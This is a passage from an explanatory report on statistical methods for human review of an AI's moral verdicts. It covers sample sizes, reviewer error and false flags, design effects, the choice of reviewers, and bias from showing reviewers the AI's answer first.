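| 2% | 0.2% | less than 0.1% |

Requiring a perfect sample mainly increases the chance of failing good systems. A system at the tolerable rate fails 45% of the time, while one at 1% is slightly more likely to pass than under the larger plan. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same figure of about 22% for a system whose true rate is half the tolerance. For severe divergences, such as excusing violence against a child, a single case may still justify action, because the organisers would want to fix it whatever the overall rate.

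Every plan is less reliable when the true rate falls between the two rates it is meant to tell apart. If the true rate is 0.5%, the larger plan's chances of passing and failing are close to even. Narrowing this range takes many more cases. The organisers would need about 3,100 to tell 0.5% from 1% with a 5% chance of error either way. High rates are much easier to tell apart. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013), a STAT T&E COE guide for US military testers, uses 86 cases to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%, with up to 12 failures allowed and a 10% chance of each mistake.

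Repeating the check makes it more likely that an acceptable system will fail at least once. Under the 1,000-case plan, a system whose error rate stays at a tolerable 0.2% has about a 48% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly checks. The plan should therefore state from the start that, after one failed month, the organisers will draw a second, larger sample before they withdraw the system.

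### The size of the stream

A bigger stream of verdicts doesn't need a proportionally bigger sample, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a sample of 299 has the same 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict whether the stream contains a million verdicts or a hundred million.

The total number of verdicts matters when reviewers check a large share of them, because each case they read leaves fewer where a divergence could be missed. If a hospital's advice tool issued only 500 verdicts and five of them diverged, checking 225 cases would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A very large stream with the same rate of divergence would require 299. Ignoring the total is safe. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records match a description, notes that the usual bound is then slightly too high.

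The total volume of answers also matters if the organisers care more about the number of bad answers than their share. With a million answers a month, keeping bad ones below 100 means a rate below 0.01%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes 29,956 checked cases with no bad answers. With ten million answers a month, the same limit means a rate below 0.001% and takes about 300,000 such cases.

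### Near-duplicate cases

All these calculations assume that each case is an independent draw. If the organisers draw every verdict separately and at random, the calculations still hold when the stream contains near-identical questions, because the sample will include them in roughly their true proportion. The assumption fails if the organisers draw whole conversations and read every verdict in each, or build a test from ten rewordings of each question. Reviewers learn much less from ten answers about the same mother and the same messages than from answers about ten different families.

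Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. ρ is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than those of any two cases, and 1 if the verdicts in a group always diverge or pass together. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. A thousand cases in groups of ten are equivalent to about 526 independent cases if ρ is 0.1, and only 100 if ρ is 1. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in the formulas for rare events is only an approximation.

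In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, the two AI judges never recorded opposite choices in the 22,471 answers where both saw a clear choice. If those answers were independent, the upper bound on the rate of opposite choices would be 0.02%. But they came from no more than 20 dilemmas, and the paper warns that the effective sample is far smaller. In the worst case, the judges would either agree on every answer to a dilemma or disagree on every one, which would leave only 20 independent cases and raise the bound to 14%.

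The organisers also have to use the same unit in the numerator and denominator when they calculate a rate. Kaur cites a report by Anthropic on an older model, Claude 2, which gave a worrying answer to four of 328 test prompts. The company had collected five answers to each prompt, so four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but Kaur could not work out the rate per answer from the published figures.

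### Stopping at a convenient moment

An ordinary bound also assumes that the organisers fixed the sample size before they saw any results. Suppose they want to claim that the rate is below 1%, but they find one divergence in 299 cases, which is too many to support the claim. One divergence in 473 cases would support it, so they keep reading. If they find a second divergence, they continue to 628 cases, where two are acceptable, and if they find a third, they continue to 773, where three are.

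Each of these tests, taken alone, has about a 5% chance of passing a system whose true divergence rate is 1%. If a team moves from one test to the next and stops as soon as the system passes, that chance rises to about 11% by the fourth test. A team that draws up to ten batches of 299 cases, discarding each one that contains a divergence, has a 40% chance of getting a clean batch to publish.

Looking at the results during a single clean run does not weaken the bound in this way. To claim a rate below 1%, the team needs 299 clean cases from the beginning, and a system with a 1% rate produces such a run less than 5% of the time, however often anyone looks. In a simulation on the blog Decision Science News, people stopped halfway to the first defect, and almost all of the upper bounds were above the true rate, so they erred on the side of caution. The bound is no longer guaranteed if a team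 finds a divergence and then keeps going, or starts over, until the result looks better.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for developers who test a system repeatedly and release it once the figures look good. It gives bounds that stay valid whenever the developer stops. A simpler remedy is to plan a few looks at the results in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With four looks and a total error of 5%, each gets 1.25%, and the first look requires 437 clean cases instead of 299.

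## What do reviewers' own errors cost?

All of these sample sizes are for reviewers who never err. But when researchers ask people the same moral question again a week later, a sizeable minority give the opposite answer.

### How often people change their own answers

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person must die so that others can live. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated the same acts again 6 to 8 days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

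On the average dilemma, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, switching between favouring and opposing the act. The share ranged from 8%, for a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five with his organs, to 20%, for someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the scale, so few were slips around the midpoint. Still, 46% of participants did not reverse on any of the six dilemmas.

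Some people may have thought again and found a better answer. To test this, the researchers brought back 241 participants for a third round. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had reversed once had about five times the odds of reversing again. Those who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People often misjudge why they changed an answer, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that reasoned changes of mind explain a small part of the instability.

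Dilemmas about runaway railway cars are very different from a case like a mother reading her son's messages. But in an earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found similar figures for general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money. Depending on the topic, 13 to 20% of answers reversed over two and a half years, and 10 to 15% over the following year. These gaps were much longer than a week, so the comparison is loose.

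Whether a case is controversial matters more. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed 19 participants in one study and 52 in another. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial choices, and 1% of the time or less on choices where nearly everyone agreed.

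*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with 404 participants, found instability of 6 to 20%. Instability was again higher on harder cases, higher among people who weighed more factors, and slightly higher among those who took longer to decide, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce.

A reversal rate is higher than the error rate of a single reading, because a slip in either of two readings can produce a reversal. Suppose each reading departs from a person's settled view with probability e, independently of the other. The two answers then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 14% implies an e of about 7.6%. Reviewers probably depart from the reference standard on such cases more often than that, because a reviewer with a settled minority view will flag a verdict that matches the panel's majority every time she reads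 it, and no consistency test will detect this.

An error rate of 10% is therefore realistic for hard moral cases, and something nearer 1% may be realistic for clear ones.

### What false flags do to the count

Reviewers flag a share s of the verdicts that diverge and a share f of those that do not. The share of all verdicts that they flag is therefore

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the organisers know s and f, they can solve this for the divergence rate:

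p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, sets out the derivation. In the earlier example, reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5% raised 65 flags in 1,000 cases. The correction gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, the true rate. The correction fails if s equals f, because reviewers then flag divergent and ordinary verdicts equally often and the flags carry no information.

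The corrected estimate is unbiased but still noisy. If reviewers have s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a sample of 1,000 verdicts will produce 108 flags on average when 1% of verdicts diverge, and 100 when none do. Chance typically moves the count by about ten in either direction. With 1% diverging, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate, and it falls below zero about 19% of the time.

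To tell a rate of 1% from zero, the organisers need a sample large enough for those 0.8 percentage points to stand out. Let q₀ be the flag rate when nothing diverges (10%) and q₁ the flag rate when 1% of verdicts diverge (10.8%). For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and has 80% power,

n = [1.645 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842 × √(q₁(1 − q₁))]² / (q₁ − q₀)²

This comes to about 8,900 cases, compared with 161 if reviewers made no errors. The organisers would raise the alarm at roughly 937 flags, but they would expect 890 even if the AI's verdicts never diverged.

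| False-flag rate (sensitivity 90%) | Flags if no verdict diverges | Flags if 1% diverge | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 179 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.9% | about 980 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.9% | about 4,280 |
| 10% | 10% | 10.8% | about 8,900 |

Nearly all of the penalty comes from false flags. Reviewers who missed three in ten divergent verdicts but never raised a false flag would need only 230 cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which applies the same formula to an AI that labels posts for a content platform, explains why. When violations are rare, the relative error in an uncorrected count is roughly the false-flag rate f divided by the true violation rate, and missed violations hardly affect it. If f is 10% and the true rate is 1%, the uncorrected count is almost eleven times the true number.

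Reviewers' errors increase the required sample much more when divergences are rarer. Detecting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases with perfect reviewers, but about a hundred times as many with these reviewers, because true divergences become ten times rarer while false flags stay just as common. Detecting a rate of 0.1% would require reviewing about 870,000 of the month's million answers.

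### If nobody knows the false-flag rate exactly

The 8,900 cases are enough only if the organisers know that f is exactly 10%. If they know only that it lies between 9% and 11%, a flag rate of 10.8% could come from reviewers with a false-flag rate of 10.8% and an AI whose verdicts never diverge, or from reviewers with a false-flag rate of 9% and an AI with a divergence rate of 2.2%. More cases would measure the flag rate more precisely, but no number of cases could separate these two explanations, because f is uncertain by a full point in either direction and the signal is only 0.8 points.

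This problem affected a well-known antibody survey. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for signs of past coronavirus infection. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, were positive, and after adjusting for who had taken part, the researchers estimated the true rate at 2.5 to 4.2%. In earlier trials, the test had given two false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected. That suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but 1.5% would still be plausible and would account for all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) allowed for this uncertainty in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* and found that the data were consistent with any infection rate from 0 to 1.8%.

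Even a tiny error rate can make a rare event appear in a survey when it never happened. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner consider a survey of 19,500 US citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong box. About 19 citizens then appear as non-citizens, and if 70% of citizens vote, the survey shows about 13 non-citizen voters even if no non-citizen voted. The 0.1% comes from interviews with the same people in 2010 and 2012, some of whom first said they were citizens and later said they were not. Ansolabehere and his colleagues argue that such errors fully explain a published estimate of non-citizen voting. The researchers who made that estimate dispute this, but the arithmetic applies to any rare category.

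### Can the organisers measure it?

The easiest way to estimate f is to have reviewers judge some cases twice. The organisers can give reviewers some of the same cases a few weeks later, in a different order, and count the cases flagged only once. If divergences are rare, nearly all the repeated cases will be ones that do not diverge, and the share flagged only once will be close to 2f(1 − f). A share of 18% suggests an f of 10%.

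This works only for errors that vary from one reading to the next. A reviewer who misunderstands the instructions, or who holds a settled minority view, will raise the same false flag twice and appear reliable. Two readings also aren't enough to work out s, f and p together, because they yield only two independent figures (the shares of cases flagged twice and flagged once). Three readings yield three, which is enough in principle if the errors are independent.

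The standard alternative is to mix in control cases, which are verdicts already known not to diverge, and count how many the reviewers flag. Medical researchers usually confirm their controls with a better test. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that validated this test against a laboratory assay included only 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from the small number of uninfected controls.

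A spot check would need far more controls than that. If the organisers estimate f from control cases and compare it with the flag rate in the real sample, they need about 18,000 control cases and 18,000 real ones to detect a divergence rate of 1%, because both figures have sampling error.

Moral controls are also hard to certify because no laboratory test exists for them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that when a person gives incompatible answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, but nobody knows which to trust without an independent way to tell. A spot check can avoid part of this difficulty because it measures only agreement, so a large panel's answer can certify a control. This works well where people largely agree, but if the public splits 52–48, most members of a panel of 101 will give the minority's answer about a third of the time.

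The cases that a panel can certify with confidence are the easy ones, and reviewers seldom err on those. Suppose the organisers measure a false-flag rate of 1% on easy controls, but the real rate across the stream is 10%. Reviewers then flag 10.8% of verdicts, and the organisers, who correct for the 1% false-flag rate, report a divergence rate of 11% when the true rate is 1%. Controls should have the same mix of easy and contested cases as the stream, even though the organisers will be less certain about the contested ones.

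They should also diverge about as rarely, because people's standards shift with what they have been seeing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer partway through, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved earlier. In a version with coloured dots, participants' standards shifted even when they were told or paid to stay consistent.

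Other experiments have found the opposite effect, in which people who rarely see a target start to overlook it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. Nobody knows which effect would dominate among people who review moral verdicts. Either way, error rates measured on a training set where half the verdicts diverge may not hold in a stream where one in a hundred does.

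### Three readers and a majority

If single readers are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to have three people judge each case separately and to count a flag only when at least two agree. For independent readers, the majority's sensitivity and false-flag rate are

s₃ = s³ + 3s²(1 − s)

f₃ = f³ + 3f²(1 − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a majority of three reviewers catches 97.2% of divergent verdicts and falsely flags 2.8% of the others. Detecting a 1% rate then takes about 2,090 cases, down from 8,900 with one reviewer. With three people reading each case, the total is about 6,260 readings, 30% fewer than one reviewer would need. If the third person reads a case only when the first two disagree, the total drops to about 4,550 with the same result.

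The saving depends on reviewers making errors independently, which is doubtful for moral cases because errors are concentrated in the contested ones. Suppose half of the cases are clear, with a false-flag rate of 1%, and half are contested, with a rate of 19%. The average is still 10%, but the majority now falsely flags 4.7% of ordinary verdicts instead of 2.8%. Even if misses remain independent, the check takes about 3,470 cases and 10,400 readings, more than single readers would need. Analysing the clear cases separately would be a better use of the money, since at a false-flag rate of 1% the check needs only about 980 of them, with one reader each.

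In *Potential of a Non-Contrast-Enhanced Abbreviated MRI Screening Protocol (NC-AMRI) in High-Risk Patients*, three radiologists examined scans for liver cancer and wrongly reported it in 9%, 18% and 28% of patients who did not have it. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong in about 8% of those patients. Because they shared errors, it was wrong in 12.8%. That was worse than the radiologist with the fewest false positives, although the majority vote matched the highest sensitivity of any single radiologist.

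Some errors affect everyone who uses the same form, so adding reviewers does not remove them. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people can rank the same two treatments in opposite orders depending on whether they choose between them or adjust a number until the two seem equally ethical. If the reference standard came from one kind of question and the reviewers answer another, all three may flag the same ordinary verdict. Showing reviewers the AI's answer first could also push them all in the same direction.

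When most readers make the same mistake, adding readers makes the majority verdict worse. For example, if each reader independently overlooks a subtle divergence 70% of the time, a majority of three overlooks it 78% of the time. In the blood-cell experiment, when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority of seven missed even more. A spot check could easily have the same problem, because a target rate of 1% is far lower than the 10% in that experiment.

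In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced such misses by raising the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the practice items on which workers got feedback. This also shifted the balance of errors towards false alarms. That trade makes sense in cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal, but it is a poor one for a spot check that aims to measure a low rate.

### A second look at flagged cases only

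Because false flags cause most of the harm, the organisers can have one person read every case and a second person independently read only the cases the first one flagged. A flag counts only if both agree.

In a sample of 1,000 with a divergence rate of 1%, the first reader raises 108 flags, nine of them correct. The second reader, with the same error rates, upholds about eight of the nine correct flags and ten of the 99 false ones. This second check requires 108 extra readings and lowers the false-flag rate from 10% to 1%.

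| Method (s = 0.9, f = 0.1, independent errors) | Divergent verdicts caught | False-flag rate | Cases needed | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 90% | 10% | about 8,900 | about 8,900 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | about 2,090 | about 6,260 |
| Second look at flags | 81% | 1% | about 1,190 | about 1,310 |

The second look needs about a fifth as many readings as the majority rule to detect a low rate. It also works better when errors cluster on contested cases. In the example where half the cases are contested, it would take about 2,200 readings instead of 10,400. The second reader should not know that the first flagged a case, so the organisers can mix in some unflagged ones.

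Other ways of using a second reader can raise false alarms. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* describes a study of chest X-rays in which independent double reading raised sensitivity from 33% to 46%, but raised the false-alarm rate from 8% to 13%. With those error rates, double reading would reduce the number of cases needed in a spot check for a 1% divergence rate by about 12%, but each case would need two readings instead of one.

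A stronger version of the second look sends each flag to a full panel instead of one more reader. If the reference standard is the majority answer of a panel of 25, the panel's answer determines by definition whether a verdict diverges, though a different 25 people might answer differently on close cases. Ignoring that variation, the panel removes every false flag, and 179 cases are enough. The first reader would flag about 19 of them, so the panel would add fewer than 500 readings. The content platform in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* does something similar when its measured rate suddenly rises. Subject experts check the most influential positive labels before anyone treats the rise as real. The false positives they find are mostly borderline material, so a moral panel would probably find that many false flags are close calls too.

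Neither version can catch a divergent verdict that the first reader passed. In the sample of 1,000, there is one such verdict among the 892 unflagged cases. At that rate, the organisers would have to draw about 2,700 unflagged cases for a second reading to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the second reader might miss it too.

This matters less for the overall rate than it seems. Suppose a panel confirms divergences in 0.9% of cases, and the organisers know only that the first reader's sensitivity is between 70% and 90%. The divergence rate is then between 1.0% and 1.3%, apart from sampling error. But that calculation assumes that the misses are spread across all kinds of divergence. If reviewers share a blind spot, such as a prejudice that also affects the AI's verdicts, they will not flag the divergences it hides, so neither a second reader nor a panel will examine them.

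## Who should review, and what should they see?

The organisers have to consider who the reviewers are, because more readings by the same kind of people won't reveal a blind spot they all share. The choice of reviewers also determines whose agreement the check measures. A panel of students and a panel of retired priests could both read carefully and still report different divergence rates for the same AI.

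### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewers | Whose views the check measures | Case for them | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of the public | People in general, on a first reading | They suit a system that advises everyone | Small groups carry little weight |
| People affected by the verdict | Those who live with the consequences | They notice harms that others overlook | They have a stake in the answer |
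| Ethicists or other professionals | A small trained group | They know the arguments or the field | They disagree, and nobody has an agreed test of moral expertise |
| Lay people given time and opposing arguments | The public as it might think after reflection | Their answers are less hasty | Whoever picks the arguments can steer the result |

In the case of the mother who read her son's messages, a representative sample of adults includes many parents but no fifteen-year-olds, who are in the son's position and might care more about the broken promise.

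Reviewers' backgrounds seem to affect their ratings most when the content concerns their own group, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts, according to *Beyond Demographics* (2025). But backgrounds can also matter for other content. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women and men differed in how harmful they found a set of AI-generated images, and the gap was nearly the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Adding women reviewers only for cases about women would therefore miss some of the difference.

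Recruiting people who care about an issue also changes the mix of reviewers. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge comments about "cancelled" celebrities, recruited people interested in the subject instead of hiring crowdworkers. Its 57 annotators were 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers, a well-informed group but not representative of the public.

### Do experts judge better?

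Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that moral expertise has no standard as clear as winning or losing a tennis match. Researchers can still test whether ethicists resist influences that almost everyone would call irrelevant, such as the order of the questions.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease would kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of the philosophers took the gamble when the wording mentioned how many people would be saved, and 79% took it when the wording mentioned how many would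 die. The figures for the other group were 43% and 83%.

The order of the cases also affected the ratings. Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five, and killing one person more directly to save five. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same if they read about the diversion first, and 56% did so if they read about it second. Only 99 specialists answered both questions, but the much larger comparison of all philosophers with other academics also showed no sign that training reduced the effect of order.

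Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction. They spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases as the other participants, but the order and wording of the cases influenced them just as much. A pause and a reminder to think are therefore unlikely to prevent these effects in lay reviewers.

Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) found slightly better results for ethicists. It tested five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned the five people saved or the one killed significantly affected lay people but not the ethicists. Across all five scenarios, however, the groups did not differ significantly, and Wiegmann conceded that the shark result would not remain significant after correction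 for multiple tests.

These experiments weaken the case for treating agreement with ethicists as a sign that a verdict is correct. But they don't rule out that ethicists' considered views are better than other people's. Ethicists may notice arguments that others miss, and the experiments used stylised puzzles instead of everyday questions.

Professionals also disagree about their own field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their reliability, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. Scores like these can be low partly because the replies are similar in quality, but that would not explain the systematic gaps between raters,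 which reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The study used interviews to trace these gaps to different clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context. A check that relied on these three psychiatrists would mostly measure their particular mix of philosophies.

### How much do backgrounds matter?

Reviewers' backgrounds made only a small difference on average in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), in which 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55.

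On some images, though, the groups differed enough to reverse the outcome. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that the group usually judged unsafe and the others usually judged safe. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary stream of images, because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed. People trained in safety policy also missed many problems of this kind, so training did not make up for a narrower range of reviewers.

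A person's background still does little to predict how they will judge a given case, so one Black woman on a panel of five can't represent Black women in general. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also warns against predicting individuals' ratings from their group.

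Organisers can also recruit by moral outlook. *D3CODE* (2024) sorted annotators into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The clusters were spread unevenly across world regions, but no cluster came from only one region. A panel balanced by age and gender could still come mostly from one or two such clusters.

### Reviewers are a sample too

The people on a panel are a sample of all the people who could have been on it, and this adds uncertainty that the number of cases doesn't capture. If different reviewers tend to flag different shares of verdicts, the variance of the measured flag rate is approximately

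variance = V_case / n + V_reviewer / r + V_rest / N

where n is the number of cases, r the number of reviewers and N the total number of readings. V_case measures how much some cases attract more flags than others, and V_reviewer how much some people flag more often than others. V_rest covers everything else, including one person's unusual reaction to one case. The square root of the total is the standard error.

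In moral judgment, the case, the reviewer and the interaction between them can each account for much of the variance. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle* examined how much concern 836 people in four countries felt for various beings. The being, the person judging and the interaction between the two each explained a substantial part of the variance. In other tasks, the cases matter far more. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that when people labelled tweets as sexist or not, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. Cases might also account for most of the variance in a stream of mostly clear moral cases, but organisers can't assume so.

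Suppose reviewers flag 10% of verdicts on average, but individual rates typically differ from that average by five percentage points, so V_reviewer is 0.0025. Let V_case be 0.03 and V_rest be 0.0575. These three values are invented, and they add up to the total variance of a single reading.

| Design | Reviewers | Readings | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, each read once | 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
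| 10,000 cases, each read once | 5 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 cases, each read once | 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 100 cases, each read ten times | 100 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

With five reviewers, reading ten times as many cases hardly reduces the error. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error would be 2.2 points, while a divergence rate of 1% raises the flag rate by only 0.8 points at the error rates used earlier. Spreading the original 1,000 readings over 100 people more than halves the error. For the check of about 8,900 cases, the organisers would need roughly 250 reviewers before differences between reviewers added no more uncertainty than everything else. They would need fewer if they measured each reviewer's false-flag rate, but that takes many control cases per person.

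Simulations of other kinds of evaluation show the same pattern. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) kept the number of documents at 100, with three judgments of each summary, and varied only the number of annotators, from 3 to 75. The power to tell two systems apart depended on the number of annotators. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used online comments that the same raters had judged in batches of 20. They simulated two AI models, one matching human ratings and the other with 30% of its answers altered at random. 500 ratings seemed enough to tell the models apart by majority vote when they ignored the batches, but they needed 2,500 when they took the batches into account.

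### Two ways to spend 1,000 readings

With 1,000 readings, the organisers could have one person read each of 1,000 cases, or ten people read each of 100. If 1% of verdicts diverge, the 1,000 cases will almost certainly include at least one divergence, while the 100 cases have only a 63% chance of doing so. But the organisers can't tell from one reading how the public divides on a case, so they can't apply an acceptance rule or a spread rule. With ten readings, they can roughly estimate that division.

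Published advice conflicts for much the same reason. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that a fixed budget can give more reproducible results with as many as 100 responses per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable when researchers spent the budget on more items with one rating each. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the best choice depended on the measure. On one set of chatbot conversations, 1,000 ratings were enough to compare the spread of answers if 100 people rated each of ten conversations, but ten cases would be almost useless for finding a rare divergence.

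For a spot check of rare divergences, it is better to start with many cases and few readers per case. The organisers could have about 700 cases read once each, then send the 75 or so flagged cases to four more people each, which takes about the same 1,000 readings. A separate set of contested cases, each read by many people, can then show whether the AI's answers vary as much as people's do.

### How pooling hides a consistent minority

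Suppose 15 of 100 reviewers object to each of the AI's verdicts about caring for elderly parents. The objections might be spread evenly, with each reviewer objecting to about 15% of the verdicts, or the same 15 reviewers might object every time. The pooled objection rate is 15% in both cases, but in the second the AI consistently contradicts a section of the public.

If the same 15% of reviewers always object, a majority rule would almost never detect the pattern, because a random panel of five has only a 2.7% chance of including at least three of them. An acceptance rule would also pass the verdicts, since the other 85% accept them. To see the pattern, the organisers have to record who gave each answer and check whether the same people keep objecting.

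Delphi, a system that predicted everyday moral judgments, shows how a minority view can disappear. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the people who supplied its training judgments were generally young, white and college-educated. In *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), one of its training datasets, 89% of the 137 workers identified as white. An early version of Delphi classified aborting a baby as murder, and a later version classified it as acceptable. The later answer may be closer to the average American view, but many Americans reject it, and Delphi's single verdict didn't show users that disagreement.

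Even a panel of 100 will include only about three people from a group that makes up 3% of the public. The organisers can recruit 50 more people from that group, report its divergence rate separately, and give its members less weight when they calculate the overall rate. Separate reporting lets the organisers see a consistent objection that the overall rate could hide. They still have to judge whether the objection is sound, since people who share a prejudice also object consistently.

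A broad sample of the public, with extra reviewers from the most affected groups, seems the best default for reviewing everyday advice. Professionals are more useful when a verdict depends on specialist knowledge, as it may when the question is whether a nurse should report a colleague. Lay people who have heard both sides could review contested cases, where first reactions are least reliable.

### What seeing the AI's answer does to reviewers

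Showing reviewers the AI's verdict before they form their own view can lead them to agree with it when they otherwise would not. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him. The advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor, and came with or without an argument.

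| Advice attributed to ChatGPT | Thought pushing was right if the advice favoured it | Thought pushing was right if the advice opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

When ChatGPT gave no argument, 77% of people agreed with it whichever side it took. A spot check that showed the verdict first could have reported 77% agreement for two AIs that gave opposite answers. The researchers chose this dilemma because advice had strongly influenced people's answers to it before, so advice may have less influence in a case like the mother's. The advice came from a 2022 version of ChatGPT, but the model's age matters little here because its recommendations influenced people about as much without an argument as with one.

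Reviewers' beliefs about who wrote a verdict may also matter. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), an early study with GPT-3.5 models, 230 people read moral judgments from people and from AI, guessed the source of each, and recorded whether they agreed. They agreed less with judgments they believed came from a machine. But in dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, they agreed more with judgments that actually came from AI.

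The participants chose their own guesses, so some may have guessed "machine" because they already disliked an answer. Krügel and colleagues randomly labelled advice as coming from ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and found no significant difference in how many people took it. The label therefore looks like a smaller problem than the verdict itself, but the organisers can easily hide it by mixing in some verdicts written by people and leaving all of them unlabelled. Reviewers will still recognise some AI verdicts by their style, since participants in Garcia and colleagues' study identified the source correctly 64 to 71% of the time. Shortening the AI's text and adding typos brought this below 60%.

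### Judging blind first

A blind-first protocol records a reviewer's own judgment before the AI can influence it. It has three steps:

1. The reviewer reads the case without the AI's answer and says whether the act was wrong or permissible. She also says which of the two answers she could accept from a thoughtful person. The organisers lock both responses.
2. She sees the AI's verdict without its reasons and says whether she objects to it. She may also change her answer about the case.
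3. She reads the AI's reasons and answers again.

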